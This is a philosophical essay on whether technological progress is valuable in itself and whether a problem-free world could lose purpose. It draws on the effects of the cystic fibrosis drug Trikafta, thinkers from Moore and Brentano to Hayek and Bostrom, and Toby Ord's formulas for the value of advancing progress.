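# Is Technological Progress Good in Itself, and Could Solving Humanity's Problems Destroy What People Value?

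## The question and the terms it depends on

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do. Philosophers disagree about why it is worth having, and much of their disagreement concerns two questions. The first is whether it is good for its own sake or only for its effects. The second is whether a world that solved its practical problems but lost purpose, identity or human control in the process could still be better than the world it replaced.

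A recent change in medicine raises both questions on a small scale. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease in which thick mucus clogs the lungs and digestive system. In 1938, when doctors first described it clinically, four of five children born with it died before their first birthday, according to The Hospitalist, a medical publication. Patients who later lived longer did so through laborious daily treatment. One patient, Andrew, spent hours every day on inhalers, airway clearance vests and medicines (University of Kansas Health System, 2026). Trikafta, a newer drug, treats the root cause. American children born from 2015 to 2019 had a predicted life expectancy of 46 years. For those born from 2020 to 2024, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Patient Registry Highlights* gives a median of 65. The Cystic Fibrosis Trust, a British charity, puts the British median at 66 and warns that there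 is still no cure (*Latest cystic fibrosis data highlights realities of the lifelong condition*).

The drug also disturbed lives that people had arranged around an early death. In *How Trikafta Changed My Life*, Menkhaus (2026) recalls learning at 15 that he was unlikely to reach 30, and says this expectation shaped his choices about education, relationships and retirement. Longreads' *After the Miracle Drug* (2024) excerpts a magazine report by Sarah Zhang in which a patient named Jenny, after a year on Trikafta, told her sister that "to no longer be actively dying kind of sucks". The certainty of dying young had comforted Jenny, because it meant she never had to worry about retirement or the loneliness of outliving a parent or a partner.

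A handful of interviews can't show how common this is. *Lived experiences of individuals with cystic fibrosis on CFTR-modulators* suggests that some patients were moving from seeing themselves as a "patient" to a "person". It also cites an earlier study of 24 adolescents, in which the sicker and older ones tended to put the disease nearer the centre of their lives. Andrew tried to think about the disease as little as possible and did not want other children to know about it.

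### Three things called progress

Suppose a health ministry that knows all this must decide whether to pay for the drug. The case for paying is very strong, but the ministry could mean any of three things by calling its decision "progress".

Technological progress could mean greater technological capability, which is what a civilisation is able to do, whether or not doing it makes anything better. For example, scientists now have a drug that treats the cause of a disease whose symptoms they could once only manage. That is an increase in capability even if no patient receives the drug.

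Technological progress could mean improvement in people's lives. *Cystic fibrosis transmembrane conductance regulator modulator therapy and lived experiences* reports that South African patients who received cystic fibrosis modulator drugs said they had milder symptoms, spent less effort on treatment, and missed less school or work. This improvement depends on the new capability, but someone has to check separately whether it happened.

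Or the ministry could mean improvement in values and institutions, such as fairer rules, wider concern for others and better ways of deciding. Trikafta does not provide these. *A qualitative exploration of the experiences of adults with cystic fibrosis* (Mwelwa, Hobson and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven adults whose genes rule out any benefit from the drug. One theme was "feeling forgotten". Although a ministry can't make the drug work for these patients, it can decide whether research on their behalf continues and whether they have a say in it. Mwelwa, Hobson and colleagues call for such patients to be more involved in research and advocacy.

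Much of the history of the idea of progress is an argument over whether these three rise together. The French Enlightenment writers Turgot and the Marquis de Condorcet were confident that they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, they held that scientific discovery and political freedom reinforce each other over the long run and together help to better humanity. Free institutions let talented people flourish, and the knowledge these people produce advances freedom. Both men allowed for setbacks, and Condorcet kept his optimism while writing during the Terror, the most violent phase of the French Revolution. But neither defined human wellbeing rigorously, so it is hard to say what would have counted as evidence against them.

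Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts* (1750) answered a prize question from the Academy of Dijon, which asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had helped to purify morals. Rousseau argued that it had corrupted them. Even readers who think his history unfair can accept his logical point that a society may grow cleverer and richer while its people become morally worse.

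The American historian Leo Marx put the doubt in its modern form in a 1987 essay, *Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?* He argued that early believers in progress had valued science and technology as means to a freer and more just society, but later generations came to treat better machines as progress in itself. He concluded that improved technology can mean progress, provided people can say what the progress is towards.

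Present-day theories mostly focus on one of the three senses. The economist F. A. Hayek was concerned with better lives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, progress is any refinement of social arrangements that better satisfies human desires, with trade as the main example. The philosopher Philip Kitcher is concerned with norms, and sees progress as refining the rules and institutions that correct "altruism failure", the basic problem of group members ignoring one another's interests. A civilisation could do well by Hayek's measure and badly by Kitcher's. Few philosophers now defend Condorcet's sweeping confidence. The encyclopedia entry describes an emerging consensus that progress is possible but local, uneven and not guaranteed.

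### Final value and the isolation test

Leo Marx complained that people had mistaken a means for an end. Assessing that complaint requires a way to tell the two apart.

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. An airway clearance vest, for example, has instrumental value because it helps clear mucus, and without mucus to clear there would be no reason to wear it. Many philosophers call final value "intrinsic value", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives "in itself" and "for its own sake" as two ways of expressing the same idea.

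The best-known test of whether something is good in itself comes from the British philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) asked readers to imagine a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and to consider whether its existence would still be good. The test helps people avoid mistaking something they cannot do without for something good in itself. It is hard to find anything good in a universe that contains only a stocked pharmacy and nobody to take the medicine, even though a real town would suffer without its pharmacy.

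Moore warned that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes "organic unities". In his example, the emotion that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony excites would be worth little in someone who was unaware of any notes or harmony, but hearing the symphony without emotion would also fall far short of appreciating it. A thing can therefore fail the isolation test and still be a necessary part of something very good. Even if technology is worthless in itself, it could still add value beyond its effects as part of such a whole.

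Moore did not list technology among the things that are good in themselves. He wrote in *The Ideal* that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty are by far the most valuable things, and that they form "the sole criterion of social progress". By that criterion, Trikafta is progress because it gives people more years with those they love. Moore thought his conclusion about affection and beauty too obvious to need much argument. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) notes that some critics have found such bald assertions troubling. They have a point, because the test helps a person see what they are judging but cannot settle a disagreement between two people who imagine the same thing existing alone and value it differently.

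The test also overlooks a kind of value that matters for questions about loss. Korsgaard (2012) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness*, a paper dating from 1983, that philosophers had merged two distinctions. One is between what is good as an end and what is good as a means. The other is between goodness whose source is the thing itself and goodness that comes from elsewhere. If we keep these distinctions separate, something can be good as an end because of its relations to other things.

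*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) criticises her argument but defends that conclusion with cases. People may value an original painting for its own sake because this artist made it, a wilderness because humans have left it untouched, or a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana. A sceptic will say that the dress is only a means to feeling connected with Diana. The paper replies that a wish for connection may explain how the admirer came to value the dress, even though the admirer does not value it merely as a means.

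If they are right, isolating a thing sometimes removes the value that the test is supposed to measure. The painting, alone in a universe, has no painter, so it is no longer anyone's original. Ways of life, long friendships and achievements that people reached by their own efforts could all have final value of this relational kind, which the isolation test would miss.

### Two claims that stand or fall separately

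With these terms in hand, the two questions become two claims.

The claim about advancement is that it is a sufficient goal, meaning that a civilisation which keeps advancing needs no other aim. Here, as in the philosopher Toby Ord's work, advancement means reaching every later stage of history earlier by some fixed amount of time. Advancement could have final value without being a sufficient goal, since something can be worth having for its own sake and still be worth less than what we give up to get it. It could also be a sufficient goal without having final value, if it reliably brought every other good, which is close to what Condorcet hoped.

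The claim about loss is that a much better world could still lack something essential. This is consistent because "better" compares the worlds as wholes, and the loss is in one part. Jenny's life after Trikafta, for example, was longer and healthier, but it lacked a certainty she had relied on.

A person can hold either claim without the other. An enthusiast can accept the claim about advancement and deny the one about loss, and a follower of Rousseau can do the reverse. A person can also hold both or neither. Someone who values discovery above everything may think that advancement is enough, and also that people in the most advanced world would have no purpose, a loss they would consider real but worth bearing. Someone else may see technology purely as a tool and yet expect a world without practical problems to lack nothing, because everyone in it would be happy. So an argument against treating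 technology as an end does not by itself show that a comfortable future would be hollow. Even if that future would be hollow, discovery could still have worth of its own.

The person who expects happiness to be enough is relying on a theory of wellbeing, a theory of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonism holds that only pleasure and suffering matter. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

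Each theory gives a different account of what Jenny lost. A hedonist counts the worry and sadness she felt, and nothing after they fade. A desire theorist asks whether she still wanted the old certainty or had only grown used to it. If a clear purpose belongs on the objective list, an objective-list theorist can say that she lost something even if she never misses it.

A thought experiment of Moore's shows how much the theories can differ. He imagined a person who forever enjoys beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, none of it real, and who never finds out. According to hedonism, this person loses nothing, since the pleasure is complete. Moore judged such a universe greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and friends exist, partly just because the person's belief is false. He was comparing universes, not lives, so a hedonist about wellbeing could agree with him and still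 insist that the deceived person is no worse off. Many people will find that reply hard to accept, but those who accept it will have little reason to fear for the people living in a future of pleasant illusions.

### The solved world

The hardest test of the claim about loss is a future in which nothing has gone wrong. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) describes a "solved world", where technology and good government have dealt with every practical problem. He supposes that people develop superintelligence (artificial intelligence far beyond human ability) safely, govern it well and make good use of the resulting wealth. People can alter human nature at will. Human labour is obsolete, and human effort of any kind no longer serves a practical purpose. Bostrom's worry about purpose starts from this last change.

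The definition sets a higher standard than most utopias meet. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that in the older, "shallow" kind, resources are still scarce but the government shares them fairly, and people still get sick but receive good, free health care. Cystic fibrosis belongs with that shallower kind. *Psychosocial Aspects of Cystic Fibrosis* (Griff, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and found that longer lives had brought adults with the disease new difficulties, including stigma at work and unstable finances. Because these patients still face struggles, their experience is good evidence that relief can unsettle people, but much weaker evidence about a world with no struggles left.

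Agatonović (2025) treats a deep utopia as a realistic goal for a technologically mature civilisation, but many readers will doubt this. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) expects many to think the topic a low priority, and reports two reasons Bostrom gives for studying it. The first is that civilisation seems to be nearing a point at which it must choose what kind of future it wants. The second is that extreme conditions show what human values consist of, much as a particle accelerator shows what matter consists of.

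The comparison with an accelerator is still useful even if no solved world ever arrives. While Moore's test removes a thing's surroundings, Bostrom's removes every practical need, and whatever people would still have reason to care about is a good candidate for final value. Like Moore's, Bostrom's test has the weakness of relying on judgements about a situation nobody has been in, made by people who have only known lives with problems. Hammerton objects instead that Bostrom gives these reasons at the start of the book but never returns to them, and that many readers may finish it unconvinced that the problem deserves such extensive attention.

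## Whether advancement has value of its own

If advancement were valuable for its own sake, people would have a reason to speed it up even when nobody gained anything by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a basic form of consequentialism under which an act is right or wrong depending only on whether its consequences are intrinsically better than those of the alternatives. A consequentialist of this kind who valued advancement for its own sake would have to weigh it against health and happiness.

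Machinery does badly on Moore's isolation test, which is to judge whether a thing would still be good if it existed alone. Defenders of the idea that technological progress is good in itself have therefore looked for its value in people's striving, in the upward direction of history, or in what people come to know and achieve.

### Movement for movement's sake

Hayek states the idea most plainly in the third chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where he writes that progress is "movement for movement's sake". The surrounding passage is more careful than this phrase, which out of context sounds like praise of change regardless of where it leads.

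Hayek denies that a society's progress is an advance towards a known goal. People discover things that nobody foresaw, and the discoveries change what they want. This makes it hard to call the result better, because the standard for judging it has changed too. He thinks we probably cannot know whether people would be less happy if progress had stopped a hundred or a thousand years ago, but he says the answer does not matter. What matters is "the successful striving for what at each moment seems attainable". He values the movement itself because people enjoy their intelligence in the process of learning and in the effects of having learned something new.

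Hayek says that the growth of knowledge and of power over nature is little guide to whether anyone will be more satisfied. His view is closer to the claim that using one's intelligence, an activity people enjoy, is valuable for its own sake, and that a progressing society gives people the most opportunity to do it.

One difficulty is that people can strive intelligently and successfully for something terrible. Two states racing to make deadlier nerve gases learn constantly and reach one attainable goal after another. If only the striving counted, their race would be as good as a race to find a vaccine. A defender can say that the striving is good and the gas is bad, but the defender is then counting results too. The same worry applies to the chapter's epigraph, a remark attributed to Oliver Cromwell that a man never climbs higher than when he does not know where he is going. An editor's note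 in *The Constitution of Liberty* records that David Hume had also quoted the remark, commenting that a man who has usurped authority can set no bounds to his pretensions.

Hayek also values progress for its results. He argues that most people can enjoy personal success only in a society that advances fairly quickly, because in a stationary one about as many people sink as rise. In *The Common Sense of Progress* (1960), a magazine reprint of the later part of the chapter, he adds that hopes of reducing poverty and improving health depend on continued progress. He argues that peace does too, because disappointed expectations in poorer countries would probably lead to war.

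Hayek acknowledges that progress is involuntary for most people and "sheer tragedy" for some, such as peasants in remote mountain valleys whose settled way of life it threatens. He thinks that if the majority could vote on every change involved, they would probably end up stopping progress altogether. He calls his own generation "captives of progress" and suggests that people may one day be able to choose again whether to go on at such a rate. This implies that he does not consider movement a sufficient goal, since there would then be nothing to choose.

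### Whether a rising history is better than a falling one

Perhaps the value lies in the direction of change. The philosopher Franz Brentano held that a change from worse to better is preferable to the reverse, even when both contain the same total good. He called this the *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress. In *The Shape of History*, Masny cites him as endorsing it as a general principle about value.

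The principle fits the rest of Brentano's ethics. Dewalque (2019) explains in *Brentano's Case for Optimism* that Brentano held something to be intrinsically good if and only if it is the object of "correct love", an attraction that a person experiences as the only fitting attitude toward it. Brentano also thought it a mistake to consider a thing's value in isolation. If a whole can deserve more love than its parts would suggest, the order of the parts may affect the whole's value.

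Suppose a society lasts for four periods of equal length, with the same number of people in each. In one history, welfare in the four periods is 2, 4, 6 and 8. In another it is 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both add up to 20, so a theory that only adds will call them equally good. Brentano's principle ranks the rising history higher. A simple way to represent this is to add a bonus for the trend:

value = total welfare + *b* × (welfare in the last period − welfare in the first)

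Here *b* is a positive number that sets how much the trend matters. If *b* is 0.5, the rising history scores 20 + 3 = 23 and the falling one 20 − 3 = 17. The formula is only an illustration, and other ways of measuring a trend would give the same ranking.

Suppose that technological capability rises from 2 to 4, 6 and 8 while welfare stays at 5. Total welfare is again 20. Welfare has no trend, so the bonus is zero and the score is 20. The score would be the same if capability had stayed at 2 or collapsed. A rise in capability is an improvement only if capability has value. To give a bonus for that rise, a defender must therefore first assume that capability is good in itself, which is the claim in dispute.

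The principle also fits advancement badly because advancement moves every later stage to an earlier date but need not change their order. A run of 2, 4, 6, 8 that starts a century sooner is still 2, 4, 6, 8 and gets the same bonus. The principle can even favour delay, since a government with a fixed stock of benefits creates a steeper rise by handing them out late. For example, a health ministry could make the country's history slope upwards by keeping a drug in storage for a generation, but few people would approve, even if the same number of patients were helped in the end.

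The preference for improvement is more persuasive when it concerns a single life. The "shape of a life" hypothesis, as roughly stated in Dorsey's *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015), is that a life is better when momentary wellbeing slopes up rather than down. The best-known discussion, Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991), compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. The two contain equal sums of momentary wellbeing, yet Velleman thinks most people would judge the first to be better. He does not commit himself to that judgement, and his argument requires only that it be reasonable, because a purely additive theory would rule it out in advance.

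Velleman says that people who prefer the improving life, if asked why, would be more likely to answer that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. A sceptic may suspect that they are tacitly imagining its good years as better than the other life's, but Velleman doubts this.

His own explanation is that later events change what earlier ones mean, and it does not depend on timing. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties, and suspects that the man would not much care which. The politician would start to care if he heard that the later success would follow a slow climb, while the earlier one would come just before a collapse. An election victory after years of toil shows that the toil was a good investment. A lottery win might raise the politician's wellbeing just as much, but it would make the toil unnecessary.

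Even if this reasoning carries over to civilisations, it doesn't show that capability is valuable in itself. Suppose one society develops its technology through centuries of research, with many failures, and a second finds the same technology described in a library left by a vanished people. Both societies reach each stage on the same date and have equal welfare throughout. On Velleman's reasoning, the first society's history is better because its efforts paid off. Capability can't explain the difference, since both societies have the same amount of it.

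Masny doubts that the reasoning carries over at all. Learning from a misfortune can redeem it only if the misfortune was your own. People today have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, but it is implausible that this cancels what the victims suffered.

Masny also offers two cases against the idea that an upward pattern is good in itself. The first is based on a scenario from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation dies and vanishes before the next one hatches, as with mayflies. In one such world, storms and earthquakes become rarer and lives improve. In another, they become more common and lives get worse. Since no generation affects any other, Masny judges the two histories equally good. In his second case, the culture is stable and only the taste of food changes. He sees no reason to care whether people enjoy their fruit and vegetables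 more in the second millennium than in the first.

A defender could reply that patterns matter only when generations affect one another, and only for goods other than pleasure. Masny considers these restrictions ad hoc. That seems a little hasty, since someone who values what generations build together has a natural reason to require that they affect one another. But a defender who adds these restrictions is valuing shared accomplishment rather than rising levels.

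Masny's own explanation focuses on what is bad about decline. He compares a history in which people become more equal by stumbling on resources with one in which people begin as equals and lose their equality through neglect. Both contain the same amount of equality overall, but the second seems worse because its people failed to preserve something valuable. On his account, such a failure is bad in itself, but successful preservation is not an extra good. A history is therefore no better simply because it rises. A rising history is usually better than a falling one only because it usually involves less neglect.

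### Knowledge and achievement as final goods

A more promising defence starts with goods that are often part of technological progress. Perfectionism is the ethical view that a good life develops what is central to human nature. The philosopher Thomas Hurka developed a modern version in *Perfectionism* (1993), arguing that human nature includes our physical nature and our capacities for theoretical and practical reasoning. Exercising the two kinds of reasoning well gives us knowledge and achievement, which are therefore good for their own sake, whether or not anyone enjoys them. In his view, knowing a law of nature that explains many facts is worth more than knowing an isolated fact, and achieving a complex project that coordinates many smaller goals is worth more than achieving a simple one.

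On this view, the development of Trikafta was good both because patients gained years of life and because scientists came to understand a disease well enough to treat its cause. If the drug had failed in its final trial, patients would have gained nothing and the achievement would have been incomplete, but whatever the scientists had learned would still have been valuable.

Hedonists will reject this, but even perfectionists should hesitate to infer that technological capability is valuable because knowledge is, since people can become more capable while knowing less. A driver who follows navigation software can reach more places than a driver with a paper map, but may know far fewer roads. A whole civilisation could likewise do more each decade while its members understood less of how it was done.

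Achievement raises a similar problem, because it usually depends on difficulty and much technology exists to make things easy. Reaching a summit on foot is much more of an achievement than getting there as a helicopter passenger. Designing the helicopter is also an achievement, so the total amount of achievement may or may not rise.

Perfectionists and Hayek would also disagree about what should happen once the great discoveries are over. Hayek thinks the value lies in learning, so he would expect a society that had stopped learning to have lost something. Perfectionists value having knowledge as well as getting it. In their view, people who understood the universe thoroughly could go on enjoying much of that good as long as each generation learned what earlier ones had found, and maintaining this understanding would matter more than advancing further.

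This is still the best case for attributing final value to progress. It explains why many people admire the discovery of a distant galaxy even though the discovery will never cure anyone or make anyone rich. But this value belongs to people who know and accomplish things, and technological progress has it only to the extent that it consists of their doing so.

### Growth as an end and growth as a means

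Some recent advocates of rapid technological change seem to value growth for its own sake. Effective accelerationism ("e/acc") is an online movement that emerged in 2022 and favours developing technology, especially artificial intelligence, as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. An early statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), claims on thermodynamic grounds that the universe favours forms of organisation that are better at capturing and using energy, and urges civilisation to follow this tendency by growing. It also says that the movement has no special loyalty to biological life.

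This argument for final value is incomplete, because a physical tendency, even a real one, does not show that its outcome is good. Iron tends to rust, but nobody has a duty to help it rust. The same document also expresses a hope of spreading consciousness beyond Earth. That is a recognisable value, but it makes growth a means to more conscious life, so growth without conscious life would be a failure by the movement's own standard.

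*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, mixes the two kinds of claim more thoroughly. It equates growth with progress and celebrates markets and innovation as a machine that spirals upward without end. Masny lists Andreessen, along with Karl Marx and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, among those who see humanity's path as the product of largely autonomous technological forces. Yet most of the manifesto is about benefits such as cheap energy, material abundance and lives saved. In one of its best-known lines, Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth". On this view, growth has instrumental value as the source of good things.

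Whether advancement is valuable in itself or only for its results affects what could count as evidence. Researchers can investigate whether a technology saved lives, what it cost and who received the gains, but their findings could not show that growth would be worth having if it saved nobody. Readers persuaded by the manifesto's examples of medicine and energy have accepted a case for particular results, so they should want to know whether the next technology will bring them too.

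In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher sets out what an argument for technological progress based on its results requires. He defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad, and he treats technology largely as a set of tools for reaching goals. He acknowledges the historian Eric Schatzberg's rival view that technology is also an expression of human creativity. Schatzberg's view could support valuing some technology for its own sake, since people might prize an early spacecraft much as they prize an original painting. That would give them a reason to make and keep remarkable things, but not to reach the next stage of history sooner.

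Danaher's argument has four premises. The facts premise describes how things are or will be. The values premise gives the criteria for judging those facts. The evaluation premise is that, by those criteria, good probably prevails over bad. The technology premise is that technology probably plays a key role in bringing this about.

He shows how Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) could supply all four. Pinker's criteria include life expectancy, child mortality, equal rights and pollution, and he argues that conditions have improved greatly by every one over the past 250 to 300 years. The technology in his argument consists of advances in farming and medicine, which Pinker traces to reason, science and humanism.

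The weak point of such a case is the evaluation premise, because things can improve without good prevailing over bad. Danaher imagines a future identical to the present except that everyone gets one more ice cream a week. That future would be slightly better, but it would not justify optimism if the world were still mostly bad. He concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism, which hold that technology is certain to make good prevail by a wide margin, are indefensible, though a modest form that relies on what people choose to do may be defensible. He also thinks that optimism about machines needs good institutions to select and check them, so even the case based on results does not treat faster technological progress as enough.

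### Output with nobody to benefit

Bostrom's paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives a strong counterexample to the idea that advancement is enough to make a future good. It questions the belief that evolution leads towards more complex and more worthwhile forms of life, and describes futures in which complexity and intelligence keep growing while everything worth caring about disappears.

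The argument starts with minds that run as computer software, which their owners can quickly copy and redesign. These minds compete for resources, and no authority limits the competition. The designs that get the most work out of a given amount of computing power can support more copies of themselves, so they make up a growing share of the population.

People enjoy jokes, dancing, games and conversation, all of which take time and energy. These activities may have survived in humans because they helped our ancestors find partners and allies, or because they displayed qualities that are hard to fake. But nothing ensures that their benefits will continue to outweigh the time and energy they take. Competition will favour minds that never play if they do more work than minds that do.

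Competition could remove consciousness as well as fun. If firms can buy mental functions such as calculation and planning as separate modules, they do not need whole minds. Consciousness might depend on a kind of organisation that whole minds have and efficient collections of modules lack. If so, and competition replaced whole minds with modules, factories and research would continue and output would keep rising. The civilisation would be far more technologically capable than ours, but nobody in it would have a life that could go well or badly.

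*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), asks whether a software copy of a human mind would suffer from working hard at its task or enjoy it. Bostrom warns readers not to project their own feelings onto such a worker. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their loved ones again, but the worker might not. If the most productive workers turned out to be happy, competition would spread happiness. The passage also treats the workers' experience as an important factor in judging whether a world of such workers is desirable, which implies that output alone does not settle the matter.

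Someone might also object to removing consciousness from the thought experiment, because perhaps any system that reasons well enough is conscious and the empty civilisation could never exist. How much this objection matters depends on what "sufficient goal" means. Some people may hold that advancement is the only thing of final value, so that more of it always makes a better world. An imaginable case is enough to challenge this view, since they would have to call the empty civilisation better than a less advanced one full of happy people. Condorcet's hope that advancement reliably brings the other goods is a prediction, which a thought experiment cannot refute. But the paper describes a way the prediction could fail, so people who believe it need a reason to think that competition will keep rewarding what people value.

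Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change what competition rewards. People who adopted it would be guiding progress by some other value and accepting less output if necessary.

A committed accelerationist could, without contradiction, accept the empty civilisation and insist that its intelligence and complexity are good in themselves. But people usually admire intelligence because it helps someone understand something or makes someone better off, and in this civilisation there is no one to understand or benefit. The accelerationist is left claiming that elaborate structure is valuable even with no one to appreciate it, and few people who imagine the case will find that claim attractive.

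The counterexample leaves open that advancement may add value as part of one of Moore's organic unities. Suppose that welfare stays at 5 in two populated worlds. In the first, people gradually work out how the stars formed and build telescopes to test their ideas. In the second, people never learn anything new. A perfectionist can call the first world better, and the example of a civilisation with no conscious members does not refute this, because nobody there understands the stars.

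The perfectionist still has to decide how much the difference is worth. If building the telescopes lowered the stargazers' welfare from 5 to 4.9, their world might still be the better one, but if it lowered their welfare to 1, most people would think the telescopes weren't worth it. And if the telescopes went on working after the last stargazer had died, the value of the discoveries would be gone.

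## What reaching each stage sooner is worth

If technological progress is worth having mainly for its results, people can ask how much a given amount of it is worth. Suppose humanity could have next year's medicine, knowledge and institutions today, and then stay a year ahead for good. Toby Ord argues that whether this would be an improvement, as most people would say it is, depends on how humanity comes to an end, which discussions of progress rarely mention.

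### Value as the area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws humanity's future as a curve over time. Its height, v(t), is the value humanity achieves per year at time t. The area under it, from now until humanity's end, is the total value of the future.

What counts towards v depends on one's theory of value. For a classical utilitarian, v is the happiness in the world at that time minus the suffering. Ord also allows v to include art, knowledge and achievement, so a perfectionist can count a civilisation's discoveries about the stars. Technological capability matters only if it makes the curve higher, because the graph plots value rather than capability.

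An advancement shifts the whole curve to the left by a small amount of time, δt. If δt is one year, then in 2049 humanity reaches the level of value it would otherwise have reached in 2050, and so on for every later year. Ord imagines all kinds of progress moving forward together, though he does not claim real efforts work so neatly. He thinks gaining even one year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive, so realistic advancements would be closer to days.

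To find what an advancement is worth, he divides the future into pieces:

- A is the value of the next δt, at roughly today's level.
- B is the value of everything after that, up to the original end date.
- C is the value of an extra δt at the end, if humanity were to continue past the original end date.

Without the advancement, the future is worth A + B. Suppose that humanity's end is exogenous, meaning that it keeps its date however fast people progress. The sun burning out is an example. Humanity then skips A, goes through B sooner and has time left for C. The change in value is (B + C) − (A + B), which is C − A. If value changes slowly around the beginning and the end, A is about v_now × δt and C is about v_end × δt, so:

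change with an exogenous end ≈ (v_end − v_now) × δt

Now suppose that the end is endogenous, meaning that it comes sooner if progress does. For example, there may be a technology that leads to extinction soon after anyone discovers it. Humanity still skips A, but it dies out before it can enjoy C. The change is B − (A + B), which is −A:

change with an endogenous end ≈ −v_now × δt

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears the same album minus one good song.

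Both results are easy to check with a very short future. Suppose humanity has ten years left, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. Advancing by a year removes the first year and leaves 54. If humanity still ends on the same date, it gets another year at about the final level of 10, so the total rises to 64, a gain of 9. If the end also comes a year sooner, the total stays at 54, a loss of 1. Adding a million years to the middle of this history would change neither result, because those years happen with or without the advancement.

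### How likely a self-made end would have to be

The Forethought essay lists supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts and the death of the sun as possible exogenous ends. The endogenous ones include nuclear war, running out of resources too early, and a slow accumulation of bureaucracy or decadence. Ord does not try to judge which kind is more likely.

Someone who is unsure whether the end is endogenous can weight the two results by their probabilities. If p is the probability of an endogenous end, the expected change from a one-year advancement is (1 − p) × v_end − v_now. This is zero when p = 1 − v_now/v_end. The arithmetic and the figures below illustrate Ord's formulas but do not come from his chapter.

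| Value of a year now | Value of a year at the end | Change with an exogenous end | Change with an endogenous end | Break-even probability of an endogenous end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +9 | −1 | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | none |

If the final years are ten times as good as the present, advancement is a good bet as long as the chance of an endogenous end is below 90%. If they are only twice as good, that chance must be below 50%.

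In the last row, later life is worse than life today, so advancement reduces total value even if the end comes on the same date. This can happen even as capability rises. If only conscious lives count, v would be zero in Bostrom's civilisation without conscious members, so reaching it a year sooner would mean losing a year of present life and gaining nothing.

If v_now is negative, skipping a year is good even when the end moves too. Someone who counts animals, and thinks the suffering on factory farms outweighs everything good about human life, might therefore favour advancement to get through the present sooner.

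*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an online reply to Ord, argues that people should act as if civilisation's end will be exogenous, meaning caused by something outside its control. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably fragile. It had probably not spread far into space, and it may have concentrated power in few hands or governed itself badly. Civilisations that last until an exogenous end are therefore likely to contain much more value, and they are the ones in which faster progress helps.

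This argument works only if long-lived civilisations also reach a high level of value per year. A civilisation can contain a great deal of value simply by lasting a long time, but the length of the future does not affect what an advancement is worth. The reply acknowledges that the odds could outweigh the stakes, for example if endogenous ends were 15 times as likely and exogenous worlds only 10 times as valuable. Ord's formulas give the same result if "10 times as valuable" means that v_end is 10 times v_now, because odds of 15 to 1 are a probability of about 94%, which is above the break-even point of 90%.

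### What the formulas take for granted

Ord assumes that each contribution to value occurs at a particular time and that the contributions can be added up. Brentano's bonus for an improving history does not fit this assumption, because it makes the worth of one period depend on the others. Averaging does not fit it either. Suppose the same number of people live in each year of the ten-year future, and someone judges that future by their average wellbeing, which is 5.5. An advancement with an endogenous end removes the first year and raises the average to 6, so it counts as an improvement. Many people will find that hard to accept, since the only change to the list of years is the loss of a good one.

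A person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, can also change the answer, because these people may not live to see a later stage unless it comes sooner. Bostrom takes up this perspective in a 2026 model of when to build superintelligence.

Ord also assumes that value matters equally whenever it occurs. Economists usually discount the future, counting benefits for less the later they come. Ord accepts that there are good reasons to discount money, such as that later recipients may be richer and get less from each dollar. But these reasons do not apply to his curve, because it measures value directly. He handles the risk that humanity will not survive by considering different end dates. He rejects pure time preference, which gives value less weight merely because it comes later, and cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when benefits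 to others would arrive.

Pure time preference can reverse the result. Suppose each year in the ten-year future counts for 10% less than the year before. The discounted total is about 30.3 without the advancement and about 32.5 after a one-year advancement with an endogenous end. The advancement now looks like a gain of 2.2, even though its only effect is that humanity loses a good year. In the Forethought essay, Ord finds this defence of progress troubling because the advancement benefits people now by taking from people in the future.

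He suspects that economists missed the problem partly because many of their models let progress continue forever. If the curve of progress has no end, shifting it to the left makes every stage arrive sooner, and there are always more stages to follow. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme that pays each group of investors with the next group's money, where the debt never comes due.

The formulas also assume that the lead lasts until the end. If it disappears before then, the change is about (v_then − v_now) × δt, where v_then is the value of a year when the lead disappears. This holds for both kinds of end, because the lead no longer changes the date of the end. A medical discovery that arrives a year early could therefore be a clear gain if it does not also bring a fatal discovery forward.

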